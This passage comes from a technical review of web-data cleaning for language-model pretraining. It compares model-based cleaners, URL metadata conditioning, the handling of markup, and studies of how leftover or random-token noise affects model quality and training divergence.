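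A second reply is to rewrite only where a page needs it. In DataOrchestra, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reads pages in pieces of up to 1,024 tokens and decides whether to drop each piece, leave it alone or clean it. Cleaning can mean deleting lines, repairing the layout and grammar, or adding explanations to educational text. For repairs and explanations, the model also writes specific instructions, such as which table to fix. The model drops or leaves alone about 35% of the pieces.

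DataOrchestra had the highest average in the table, and its HellaSwag score did not drop. But part of its gain may not come from cleaning, because the added explanations contain knowledge from the rewriting model that was not on the page.

It is also expensive. Processing 40 billion tokens took about 782 exaFLOPs, or $7.82 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training cost is six operations per parameter per token, which for the 7-billion-parameter model gives

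$$6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times (30 \times 10^9) = 1.26 \times 10^{21}.$$

Cleaning the data therefore took more than half as much computation as training the model. For the 0.5-billion-parameter models, trained on 20 billion tokens, it took about 13 times as much as the training. Every method in the comparison got the same number of training tokens, but not the same total computation. At the smaller size, dropping bad pieces and deleting noisy lines raised the average from 37.6 to 39.1 using 97 exaFLOPs, and DataOrchestra raised it to 40.0 using eight times as much. A team that trains many models on one corpus can spread this computation across them, while a team that trains one small model would do better to just drop bad pieces and delete noisy lines.

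### One model for extraction, editing and rewriting

Editors such as ProX and UltraX start from text an extractor has already produced, so they can't restore what it lost. Yu and colleagues give the example of a news story about climate change and Africa's water. The extractor, resiliparse, returned a sidebar of trending headlines and none of the article, so ProX and UltraX could only tidy up the headlines. On a page about an aircraft, resiliparse ran the cells of a table together, so "USA 2002 225 225 2 8" became "USA200222522528".

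ReScraper, their alternative, is a single model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads all the visible text of a page as numbered lines, with menus and footers still in place. It first lists the lines that are not main content, an operation called *extract*. It then chooses one of four others:

- *Keep* leaves the remaining text as it is.
- *Edit* removes more lines, or strings within lines.
- *Delete* discards the page.
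- *Rewrite* replaces the page with new text.

ReScraper learned from three larger or more specialised teachers. Dripper, the model-based extractor, selected the lines to extract. Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose language model, marked which pages to keep, edit or delete. RePro rewrote the deleted pages that scored at least 1 out of 5 for educational value on the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The first round of training used 1.38 million examples, almost none of them rewrites, because deciding what to remove is easier than writing a page. The second round used 131,000 examples, 30% of them rewrites.

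On about 5,000 test pages, extraction removed 58% of the tokens. Nearly 90% of the removed words came from blocks at the very start or end of a page. Deleting pages removed another 6% of the original tokens, and editing and rewriting each removed about 1%. The typical edited page lost one more line of about six words.

Yu and colleagues ran ReScraper on the same 18.0 million pages as the rule filters and trained models of three sizes on the result. All the other methods in the table, including "raw text", started from resiliparse's output.

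| Cleaning method | Unique tokens | Core, 400M | Core, 1.4B | Core, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 17.7 billion | 0.133 | 0.225 | 0.280 |
| C4 rules | 5.1 billion | 0.137 | 0.214 | 0.241 |
| RefinedWeb rules | 7.0 billion | 0.126 | 0.253 | 0.301 |
| FineWeb rules | 5.2 billion | 0.147 | 0.230 | 0.279 |
| ProX, edits only | 11.8 billion | 0.143 | 0.234 | 0.297 |
| UltraX | 10.8 billion | 0.139 | 0.262 | 0.306 |
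| DataOrchestra | 13.6 billion | 0.146 | 0.256 | 0.307 |
| ReScraper | 7.4 billion | 0.153 | 0.273 | 0.318 |

Every rule set did worse than raw text at some model size, even RefinedWeb's, which did so at 400 million parameters. The three editing systems and ReScraper beat raw text at every size. ReScraper scored highest each time, even though the largest model made about 7.5 passes over ReScraper's text.

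ReScraper's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. Yu and colleagues repeated the smallest experiment with five random seeds. ReScraper averaged 0.154 and UltraX 0.142, each with a standard deviation of about 0.004, so that difference is reliable, but they did not repeat the larger runs. They also chose the final version of ReScraper from several candidates by its Core score at 1.4 billion parameters. The other candidates scored between 0.254 and 0.266, a range that includes UltraX's 0.262. The result at 2.8 billion parameters is better evidence because they did not use it to choose the final version.

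To find out which operations mattered, they switched them off one at a time and trained new 1.4-billion-parameter models.

| Operation left out | Unique tokens | Core | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 billion | 0.273 | |
| Edit | 7.8 billion | 0.267 | -2.4% |
| Rewrite | 6.6 billion | 0.252 | -7.8% |
| Delete | 9.1 billion | 0.250 | -8.8% |
| Extract | 14.1 billion | 0.228 | -16.6% |

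The loss was largest without extraction, which leaves menus and footers on every page. The choice of extractor seems to matter much less. The scores of four extractors differed by up to 0.019 at 400 million parameters but by at most 0.003 at 1.4 billion, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the choice matters less as models grow. Two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend, though, and the loss of tables that Li and colleagues found would not show up in Core.

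The ablation partly weakens the case for editing. Removing boilerplate line by line helps a great deal, but ordinary extractors already do most of that. The finer edits inside the main text, which extractors can't make, contributed least. ReScraper's lead also depends on rewriting. Without rewriting, it scores level with RefinedWeb's rules and below UltraX, which doesn't rewrite pages.

ReScraper took 494 hours on H200 GPUs to process the 18.0 million pages. UltraX took 180 hours, ProX 147, Dripper 1,366 and DataOrchestra 1,652. At ReScraper's rate, the November 2026 crawl would take about 60,000 hours. Training the 1.4-billion-parameter model took just 240 hours, so here too the cleaning makes economic sense only for larger models or for a corpus that many models share.

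Yu and colleagues measured how faithful the rewrites were with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts by meaning and gives identical texts a score of 1. The rewrites averaged 0.89 against the text they replaced, and almost all scored above 0.80. These scores suggest that the rewrites stay on the subject, but BERTScore is poor at detecting invented facts. The score would hardly change if a rewrite of the bridge story moved the reopening from 1 May to 1 June.

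## The case for keeping markup and source labels

Besides menus and notices, extractors discard the page's web address, and many also lose headings, table layout and the symbols in formulas. Some researchers think this material is worth keeping because it helps a model identify the kind of text it is processing. A joke about Apple's Tim Cook and a biography of him may use many of the same words, but the biography is a much better source of facts. Ordinary training treats the two alike, and an address or heading would help the model tell them apart.

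This view is compatible with removing cookie notices, since an address can come from the crawl record and formulas from the HTML.

### How MeCo uses web addresses

*Metadata conditioning* means training with information about a document, such as its web address, placed before its text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) introduced a version called MeCo. With MeCo, the bridge story would begin like this:

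```
URL: www.harrowvalleycourier.example

Mill bridge to close for six weeks
```

The model reads the address, but the training program computes the loss only on the document's own tokens. For an address $u$ and a document with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid u, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

The model therefore learns to use the address without learning to predict it. In early tests, also training the model to predict the address slightly lowered benchmark scores. This is a reason not to rely on a site's menu as a label, even if it contains the site's name, because ordinary training would also teach the model to predict the menu.

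Gao and colleagues include web addresses with documents for the first 90% of training and leave them out for the last 10%, which they call the cooldown. The model has to work without addresses because most prompts don't include one. A model trained with addresses throughout averaged 50.3 out of 100 on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. The average was 56.4 when the unlabelled 10% was mixed evenly through training and 56.7 when it came at the end.

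These scores are for models with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens from the DCLM corpus. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo did as well with a third less data. Gao and colleagues also tried other model sizes and corpora:

| Parameters and corpus | Ordinary training | MeCo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, DCLM | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| 1.6 billion, DCLM | 55.7 | 56.7 |
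| 1.6 billion, RefinedWeb | 53.2 | 54.0 |
| 1.6 billion, C4 | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| 3 billion, DCLM | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| 8 billion, DCLM (80 billion tokens) | 57.8 | 58.4 |

The gains are small, and each score comes from a single run. To estimate the random variation, Gao and colleagues repeated the last 10% of one ordinary run with three different sets of data, and the average score varied by only about 0.1. This probably understates the variation between full runs, because all three shared the first 90%. But gains in all six comparisons would be unlikely if addresses made no difference. The gain was also about as large on DCLM as on C4, even though a quality classifier had already filtered DCLM, so labels seem to add something that filtering doesn't.

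A user can also put a web address in front of a prompt to steer the finished model. On CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, a MeCo model scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Gao and colleagues also made up a suitable address for each of the ten benchmarks, such as "www.factquizmaster.com". These raised the MeCo model's average from 56.7 to 57.2, but the ordinary model's by only 0.1.

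### What the model gets from an address

To find out which part of the address matters, Gao and colleagues trained the 1.6-billion-parameter model with other labels.

| Label | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.7 |
| Ending of the domain name | org | 56.2 |
| Domain name | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Full address | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates | 56.8 |
| Random string for each domain | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 |
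| Topic chosen by a language model | Technology leader biography | 56.6 |

The random strings worked as well as the real names, even though a string like "7dsjuj3a-olp0" gives no hint that a page comes from an encyclopedia. A model can learn from it only that pages with the same string belong together. Gao and colleagues conclude that labels help mainly by grouping documents, and that their meaning isn't important for training. Meaning presumably does matter for steering, because a made-up address can work only if the model associates its words with something.

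When Gao and colleagues kept only the most frequent web addresses and marked the rest "unknown", the models did worse than with all the addresses. Topic labels worked almost as well as addresses, but generating them took about 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly as much as training the model. Addresses don't need to be generated, because most web corpora already record them.

It isn't clear why grouping helps. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn which groups are most useful and give them more weight, or may simply form a better-organised representation of the corpus. The first explanation would fit an earlier experiment that Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) cite, in which labelling junk documents helped a model use its capacity more efficiently.

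### Which labels help

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared three kinds of label: full web addresses, FineWeb-Edu's quality scores, and categories that combined one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, labelling 90% of the text and mixing in the unlabelled 10% throughout.

Of the source labels tested, only web addresses helped. On five-shot prompts, which show the model five solved examples before the question, a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. The model trained with addresses averaged 47.8 over nine benchmarks on these prompts, compared with 46.7 for the ordinary model. The gap shrank on zero-shot prompts, which contain only the question, where the model trained with addresses scored 46.9 and the ordinary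 model 46.7.

Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo's schedule, which ends with unlabelled text, and found no gain over ordinary training. They suggest that differences in data, models or testing software may explain this.

A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), found that the other labels had been too coarse. Because FineWeb-Edu leaves out pages that score below 3, the rounded scores in the earlier study had only three values. The new study used scores with one decimal place and free-form topic descriptions written by a language model. The results below are five-shot averages.

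| Label before the text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full address | 47.7 |
| Quality score, rounded | 46.6 |
| Quality score, one decimal place | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 categories | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 |
| The same five new tokens on every document | 47.1 |

Models trained with the finer quality scores or with addresses matched the ordinary model's final result after 60 billion tokens, and the model trained with free descriptions matched it after 80 billion. This agrees with MeCo's results. Freely chosen topics also helped there, and the ending of a domain name, a very coarse label, helped less than the whole name.

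The small gain in the last row is harder to explain, because five identical tokens carry no information about a document. Fan and colleagues found that the model's attention to these tokens differed between good and poor documents, so it may have used them to form its own rough quality label. Two plain marker tokens with nothing between them had no such effect.

Combining two good labels did not work better than using one. A model given both web addresses and fine-grained quality scores learned faster at first but finished about level with the ordinary model. It didn't seem to use either label consistently, and Fan and colleagues don't have a clear explanation.

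Lower training loss with full addresses isn't good evidence of a better model, because the last part of an address often repeats the headline, such as "mill-bridge-to-close", and a model can copy those words to predict the start of the story. On benchmarks, the domain name alone scored 47.2 and the last part alone 46.9, both below the full address. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no difference between domain names and full addresses.

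### Why labels can hurt on short prompts

Higuchi and colleagues studied the effect of prompt length in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They used artificial languages so they would know exactly what each label meant. A program built each sentence in five rounds, replacing every symbol with two or three new ones. Each round used one of two sets of rules, which gives $2^5 = 32$ possible grammars. A label showed which set the program had used in the first round, the first three rounds or all five.

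Half the training sentences had labels, but none of the test sentences did. The models had to continue sentences from their beginnings, and the table shows how often the full sentences were grammatical.

| Rounds labelled in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
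| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

The models trained on detailed labels almost always failed with five-token prompts. With longer prompts, the models trained on one or three labels usually did better than the unlabelled model.

Suppose $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the continuation and $j$ the missing label. The probability of a continuation is then

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_j p(y\mid x,j)\,p(j\mid x).$$

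Labels make it easier to learn $p(y\mid x,j)$, the probability that a text $x$ of a known kind $j$ continues with $y$. But a model that often sees the label in training learns less about $p(j\mid x)$, which is how to infer the kind of text from its words. A long prompt makes this inference easy, so the model benefits from what it learned with labels. A short prompt contains too little information for the model to infer the kind of text.

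This would explain why addresses helped on five-shot but not zero-shot prompts, since five solved examples indicate what kind of text comes next. MeCo's main results also come from five-shot prompts. But addresses did no harm on zero-shot prompts, probably because even a short English question contains more clues than five artificial symbols.

The results fit less well for detailed labels. The most detailed label was the least useful in the artificial languages, while *Beyond URLs* found that finer labels were better, possibly because five labels completely determine the grammar, whereas a web address leaves most of a page's content undetermined. Prompt length also can't explain why Fan and colleagues failed to reproduce MeCo's gain, because both groups used five-shot prompts. The evidence for including web addresses is fairly good, but it's unclear when in training to leave them out.

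At least one released model was trained with labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes putting the content type, language, domain and source before each training text. For part of training, the developers included the label tokens in the loss, though Gao and colleagues had found this slightly harmful. The developers later excluded them, reasoning that the model had by then learned to use the labels.

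### Markdown, formulas and code

Markup shows what role a piece of text plays. Markdown is a simple way to write it in plain text, with a hash sign before a heading and an asterisk or hyphen before a list item.

Developers disagree about whether to keep markup. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Markdown harmed a model trained mainly on web data, so Llama 3's developers removed all Markdown markers. But they processed pages with mathematics and code separately to preserve their structure. E. M. Freeburg, an independent researcher, quotes this passage in *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026). Marin, an open project that builds language models, instead converts pages from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and a site for scientific papers into Markdown, according to its *Dataset Card*.

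Formatting matters more in formulas and code than in headings. A heading without its hash sign still has the same words, but lost formatting can break code or change what a formula means, as when $x^2$ becomes "x2". Li and colleagues found that the choice of extractor can also greatly affect how well models answer questions about tables.

Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC-Math*, tried to recover formulas that earlier corpora had damaged. They took the addresses of pages in existing mathematics datasets and went back to the original HTML in 98 Common Crawl snapshots, which gave them about 230 million pages. They then processed each page in two steps:

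1. Lynx, a browser that displays only text, laid out the page roughly as a reader would see it. This kept equations and indentation, but also menus.
2. Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, removed the menus and rewrote the formulas in LaTeX, the usual notation for mathematics.

After filtering and deduplication, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had a dataset of 133 billion tokens, Nemotron-CC-Math. To test it, they took an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on 9 trillion tokens and trained it on 300 billion more, 30% of them from the mathematics dataset being tested. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the model scored 44.2 with Nemotron-CC-Math, 34.6 with FineMath and 31.6 with MegaMath. The last two are earlier datasets made from web pages. On MBPP+, a set of Python tasks, it scored 43.5 with Nemotron-CC-Math, 29.2 with FineMath and 38.9 with MegaMath. The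 researchers attribute the gain in programming to keeping code that earlier pipelines had often dropped or damaged.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of formulas, because the new dataset also differs in cleaning and size. Each run used about 90 billion tokens of mathematics, enough to go through FineMath's 34 billion tokens more than twice but not to use up Nemotron-CC-Math. Repetition can't fully explain the differences in MATH scores, though, because MegaMath has 264 billion tokens and scored lowest. If intact formulas were responsible for much of the gain on MATH, one would expect a smaller gain on GSM8K, whose arithmetic problems are mostly in plain words, and there the lead over FineMath was only 0.6 points.

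### How much markup corpora contain

*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues that filters for high-quality text indirectly favour Markdown, because many technical and educational sites use it. It adds that no precise figures for Markdown's share of training data are public. Freeburg set out to measure the amount of markup in corpora.

The measure is called *clean-window survival*. A program cuts each document into windows of $W$ tokens and computes

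$$S(W)=\frac{\text{windows with no structural markup}}{\text{all windows}}.$$

Structural markup means Markdown headings, list markers, horizontal rules and quotation marks at the start of a line (the ">" sign, not inverted commas). Code and table marks don't count. A document shorter than $W$ tokens isn't included at all. Freeburg applied the measure to 13 public corpora, including these:

| Corpus | Median document, tokens | Documents with markup | $S(8{,}192)$ |
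|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 244 | 4.0% | 0.889 |
| FineWeb | 388 | 21.5% | 0.603 |
| DCLM | 614 | 27.2% | 0.505 |
| FinePDFs | 1,230 | 56.5% | 0.522 |
| PDFs in the Olmo 3 data | 5,056 | 74.0% | 0.153 |
| Books in Dolma | 77,297 | 33.0% | 0.866 |
| UK parliamentary debates | 45,251 | 23.6% | 0.930 |

C4 has little markup partly because its punctuation rule deletes most headings. The PDFs in the Olmo 3 data have a lot of it because a vision-language model converted them from page images and marked their structure.

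The exact figures are uncertain. Freeburg didn't save the details of the original measurements and can't regenerate seven of the first ten rows. A new check gave 0.271 for the Olmo 3 PDFs and a larger sample gave 0.296, though the PDFs still had the lowest score of the six corpora checked. C4 scored 0.870, but from only 23 windows, because few of its documents reach 8,192 tokens. The 0.889 figure therefore describes C4's rare long documents rather than its typical page.

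### Does the heading or its symbol matter?

Freeburg next used three versions of the same books to test how headings affect a model's predictions. One had Markdown headings such as "## CHAPTER IV.", one had the same words on their own line without Markdown, and one had no headings. Five models, with 0.6 to 8.2 billion parameters, predicted passages of ordinary prose from the chapters.

Deleting the heading made the prose harder to predict for all five models. The loss rose by 0.00022 to 0.00058 nats per byte (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). At four or five bytes per token, that raises perplexity by only 0.1 to 0.3%, averaged over long passages. In a separate test on all of *Moby-Dick*, the loss rose by 0.0335 nats per byte over the first 16 tokens after a deleted heading, which raises perplexity by roughly 15%. The effect disappeared after about a thousand tokens.

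Removing only the hash signs had no detectable effect on how much the models benefited from earlier text. Freeburg later added a sixth model, which gave the same result, though it predicted the prose very slightly better without the hash signs.

If this holds for news pages, whether an extractor writes the bridge story's headline as a Markdown heading or a bare line makes little difference, but C4's rule removes a useful cue by deleting the headline. The deletion experiment is a narrow test of this, since it used only 12 literary works, whose chapter headings were plain labels. The result doesn't contradict Llama 3's, because Freeburg tested how already trained models read Markdown, while Llama 3's developers were concerned with how training on Markdown affects a model.

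Freeburg proposes training on some books with headings and some without, so that the model gets practice at both. If a heading always marks a new chapter, a model may never need to learn to recognise a new chapter from the prose.

Before the experiment, Freeburg registered a prediction that PDF converters would invent headings in continuous prose, but the nine converter set-ups tested on 50 documents marked slightly less structure than the originals had. None of the nine used a vision-language model, so the test provides little evidence about the converter behind the Olmo 3 PDFs. Some of the converters also added much more markup to real publishers' PDFs than to the ones Freeburg had typeset for the test.

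All of this is the work of one independent researcher, Freeburg, who hasn't trained a model on any of the three versions. Freeburg estimates that a proper comparison, with three one-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens each, would take about 3,100 GPU-hours.

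## Does leftover text lower a model's abilities or upset its training?

Leftover text could harm a model in three ways. It might only waste training: if a tenth of the training tokens come from menus, the amount of good text the model sees falls by a tenth. It might also make the model learn less from the good text it does see. Or it might make training unstable, so that the loss suddenly jumps or a whole run fails.

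An experiment has to hold the amount of good text fixed and add residue to it to separate waste from damage. If the model does just as well as one trained without the residue, the residue only wasted computation. Most tests on real web pages instead hold the total number of tokens fixed, so they measure waste and damage together.

### Tests on real web pages

The best-known comparison is in *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper behind the DCLM project. Its developers extracted text with resiliparse and with trafilatura, and also used Common Crawl's own WET text. They applied RefinedWeb's rules to all three versions and trained a model of about one billion parameters on each, with the same recipe and number of tokens. The scores below are multiplied by 100.

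| Source of the text | Core (22 tasks) | All 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | 24.1 | 13.4 |
| trafilatura | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| WET files | 20.7 | 12.2 |

On Core, the WET model was 3.4 to 3.8 points behind, more than the one or two points that repeated runs of this size can differ by. On the full set of tasks, it was only 0.3 points behind trafilatura. *DataComp-LM* acknowledges that its developers couldn't properly study how much results vary between runs.

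Two other teams got the same result with different pipelines. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues trained models on 28 billion tokens of either WET text or trafilatura text. They applied a language filter but almost no other cleaning and no deduplication, and the trafilatura text was clearly better. Gowtham and colleagues trained the same model on four versions of the text, and it scored 40.6% with WET text, 44.0% with resiliparse, 44.3% with trafilatura and 44.7% with jusText.

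A model trained on nearly raw page text does worse, but this may be only because it saw less good text, without the leftover text doing any other harm. WET text includes most of what is visible on a page, and in Yu and colleagues' sample, 58% of it was not main content. RefinedWeb's rules would remove some of that, but the WET model may still have had only about half as much good text as the others. *DataComp-LM* shows roughly how much halving the text lowers scores. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.9 on Core after training on 280 billion tokens of DCLM's best data and 44.1 after 140 billion. With FineWeb-Edu, the scores were 41.9 and 38.7. These drops of 4.8 and 3.2 points are about as large as the WET gap, though the comparison is loose because the models were bigger.

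The same explanation would also apply to Yu and colleagues' ablation, in which leaving menus and footers on every page lowered the Core score by about a sixth.

It is harder to judge the effect of the smaller amounts of residue that a normal extractor leaves. Resiliparse let through far more boilerplate than trafilatura in Foley's tests, yet models trained on trafilatura's text scored only 0.4 points higher in *DataComp-LM* and 0.3 points higher in Gowtham and colleagues' test. *FLUX* (2026), which describes another web data pipeline, reports a larger difference. Models of about 530 million parameters, trained on 10.6 billion tokens, scored 43.3% with trafilatura and 40.9% with resiliparse. Trafilatura extracted only 35.5 billion English tokens from the same files, compared with resiliparse's 54.6 billion, but training was too short to use up either set.

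All three results favour the cleaner text, but two of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. None of the results isolates the effect of leftover text, because extractors also differ in the good text they lose. Li and colleagues found with tables that this loss can matter a great deal.

### The AICC comparison

Ma and colleagues extracted text from two early-2023 Common Crawl snapshots with trafilatura and with their own model-based extractor, Dripper. They put both versions through the same deduplication, language filter, Gopher rules and safety filters. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 62 billion tokens of Dripper's text averaged 50.82% over 13 benchmarks, and one trained on trafilatura's text averaged 49.74%.

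Ma and colleagues call this direct evidence that extraction quality affects a model's abilities. The design supports this, since the crawls, the filters, the model and the number of training tokens were all the same. But the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of leftover text, because Dripper's main advantage seems to be the good text it recovers. Its documents were on average 1.16 times as long as trafilatura's, and after filtering its version had 372 billion tokens, compared with 317 billion for trafilatura's.

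Two other results support the same explanation. Ma and colleagues had a language model choose between the Dripper and trafilatura versions of 10,000 pages. It chose the Dripper version in 75 to 98% of cases when that version was longer, and the trafilatura version in 51 to 92% of cases when Dripper's was shorter. This may only reflect a bias toward longer text in the judging model. The benchmark gain was largest on general knowledge, at 1.9 points, compared with 0.5 on reasoning and 0.4 on reading comprehension. Recovered paragraphs would explain extra knowledge better than removed menus would.

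The size of the gain is uncertain because each version had only one run. Ma and colleagues tested both models 15 times during training. Dripper's model scored higher in 14 of the tests, and its average lead over all 15 was about 0.7 points. At 54.5 billion tokens it was very slightly behind, after its score fell 0.8 points from the previous test. Its final lead of 1.08 points is therefore not much larger than the fluctuations in its own score.

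### Junk that slows the learning of facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, ran an experiment that does hold the good text fixed. They generated short biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Because a program had picked every fact at random, they could calculate the minimum number of bits a model must have stored to reproduce the facts as accurately as it did. GPT-2-style models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

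They then filled seven-eighths of the training tokens with junk and the rest with useful biographies. They trained eight times as long, so that each useful fact still appeared 100 times. One kind of junk was biographies of 100 million other people, so many that most never appeared in training. The other kind repeated the facts of just 1,000 people many times in different words.

| Junk | Times each useful fact appeared | Loss of capacity for useful facts |
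|---|---|---|
| Varied | 100 | up to 20-fold |
| Varied | 300 | 3-fold |
| Varied | 600 | 1.5-fold |
| Varied | 1,000 | 1.3-fold |
| Highly repetitive | 100 | none |
| Varied, with a label on useful text | 100 | 2-fold |
| Varied, with a label on useful text | 300 | none |

The last column compares each model with one that saw every useful fact 100 times and no junk.

The varied junk did real damage, since the model trained on it had just as many chances to learn the useful facts. It slowed the learning of everything else, and more training recovered most of the loss. The junk didn't fill up the model's memory, because the models learned almost nothing from biographies that appeared about once at most. The slowdown likely happens because each new junk biography pushes the weights in a new direction, while 1,000 repeated ones soon become predictable and hardly change the weights.

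If that is right, the kind of leftover text matters more than the amount. The cookie notice in line 2 of the bridge story should do little damage, because millions of pages contain nearly the same words. The teaser, the share count and the image hash are closer to varied junk. Allen-Zhu and Li's example of useless web text is the serial number of a random product.

The label was a special token at the start of every useful biography. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of Wikipedia's paragraphs, which is much the same idea as MeCo. The model learned to prioritize text with the label, even though nothing in its training explained what the label meant.

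The label result also gives reason to doubt that the 20-fold loss applies to web pages. The experiment's junk used the same sentence patterns as the useful text, so the model could not tell them apart without a label. A web page's menu looks nothing like an article, so its form works somewhat like a label. The experiment also used an extreme share of junk. Navigation and legal text made up 1.9% of the lines in Henriksson and colleagues' sample of FineWeb, and nobody has repeated the biography experiment with a share near that.

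### Random tokens and the average loss

Other studies use random tokens to stand in for garbled web text. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained 124-million-parameter models on OpenWebText, a corpus of 8 billion tokens, after adding random tokens at shares of 1%, 5% and 20%. They drew the random tokens from the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 and made about 100 of those more common than the rest, as in real garbled text. They measured the loss on clean text.

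Ru and colleagues found that 5% noise raised the loss by only 0.2%, and 20% noise raised it by about 1%. The difference was smaller still when they compared models that had taken the same number of training steps on clean text, so part of the increase came from noise taking the place of clean text.

Their explanation starts from the assumption that no opening words could belong to both a real text and a random one. The model can then treat the two as separate problems. If $\alpha$ is the share of noise, the total loss is

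$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}.$$

Let $p_c$ and $p_n$ be the typical probabilities that the model gives to the correct next token in clean text and in noise (formally, $e^{-\mathcal{L}}$ for each). Suppose the model gives up a small amount $\epsilon$ of $p_c$ in order to predict noise better. Random tokens have almost no pattern to learn, so it gains only $\epsilon/k$ on the noise, where $k$ is much larger than 1. The total loss changes by about

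$$(1-\alpha)\frac{\epsilon}{p_c} - \alpha\frac{\epsilon}{k\,p_n}.$$

This is positive, meaning that the trade makes the model worse overall, whenever

$$\alpha < \frac{k\,p_n}{p_c + k\,p_n}.$$

Below that share of noise, the best possible model does as well on clean text as it would without the noise. The argument applies only to the best possible model, though, and Ru and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't analyse how noise affects the course of training.

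They also report that noise can lower accuracy on later tasks by about 1.5%, but this drop depended on the type of noise and the classifier. They froze each model and trained small classifiers on its output for four tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. With the simplest type of classifier, accuracy averaged 71.2% for the clean model, 71.1% with 5% noise and 71.3% with 20%. Accuracy fell to 69.8% for a separate model whose noise clustered on a couple of thousand neighbouring entries in the vocabulary. With a slightly larger classifier, that model scored 71.1% and the clean one 71.0%.

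Ru and colleagues' settings also imply that each model went through the corpus roughly 24 times, so losing a twentieth of its training to noise removed about one of those passes. In a run that uses most pages only once, the same share of noise would leave some pages out of training entirely.

Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied that second situation in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*. They trained 160-million-parameter models on C4, replacing a share of the training sequences with random tokens. The table shows the loss on clean text, averaged over three runs.

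| Share of noise | After 10,000 steps | After 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.627 | 3.506 |
| 10% | 3.659 | 3.529 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 3.582 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 3.656 |

These figures give an estimate of how much of the harm was waste and how much was damage. A model trained for 20,000 steps with 50% noise sees about as much good text as one trained for 10,000 steps with none. Its loss was 0.029 higher than the shorter run's, which is the damage, and 0.150 higher than that of a clean 20,000-step run, which is the total harm. About four-fifths of the harm was therefore waste. The split is approximate because the noisy run and the shorter clean run lowered their learning rates on different schedules, but it is consistent with Ru and colleagues' conclusion that random text does little damage to what a model learns from good text.

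### Runs that diverge

A low average loss doesn't help a developer whose training run fails halfway. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that traced tarpit pages, looked for such failures in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*. They started with clean text from the data for Llama 4 and inserted random tokens between the real ones in every document. They drew the random tokens from sets ranging from five to 200,000 distinct tokens.

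A run counted as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats per token above its lowest point for at least 600 steps in a row. Two runs that differ only in their random seed can end differently, so the reported figure for each setting is the share of 20 runs that diverged. None of the runs on clean text diverged.

Noise made training runs diverge, more often when it contained fewer distinct tokens. The choice of tokens made almost no difference, even between very common ones and ones that never appeared in the clean text. Inserting noise between real tokens was worse than overwriting them.

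With noise made from five tokens, a 10-layer, 540-million-parameter model diverged in none of its runs at 30% noise and in all of them at 70%. Larger models diverged more easily, mainly because they had more layers. Widening a 10-layer model from 540 million to 3.4 billion parameters changed the results only a little, while going from 5 layers to 35 changed them a lot. The 35-layer model, with 2.5 billion parameters, diverged in 3 of 20 runs (15%) at only 5% noise, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere between about 3% and 38%.

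The failures seem to start in the attention mechanism, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. It scores every pair of tokens by multiplying two vectors, a query and a key. If the scores grow too large, nearly all of a token's attention goes to a single other token and training becomes unstable. Noise caused training to diverge in settings where the largest score had passed about 1,800 by step 1,000. When Zhang and colleagues instead caused failures with too high a learning rate, the threshold was about 4,000, so a developer can use the scores to tell the two problems apart.

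A known fix called QK-layernorm, which rescales the queries and keys before the multiplication, prevented every divergence, even at 70% noise. But it can't restore the lost text, and among the runs that stayed stable, more noise still meant a higher loss on clean tokens.

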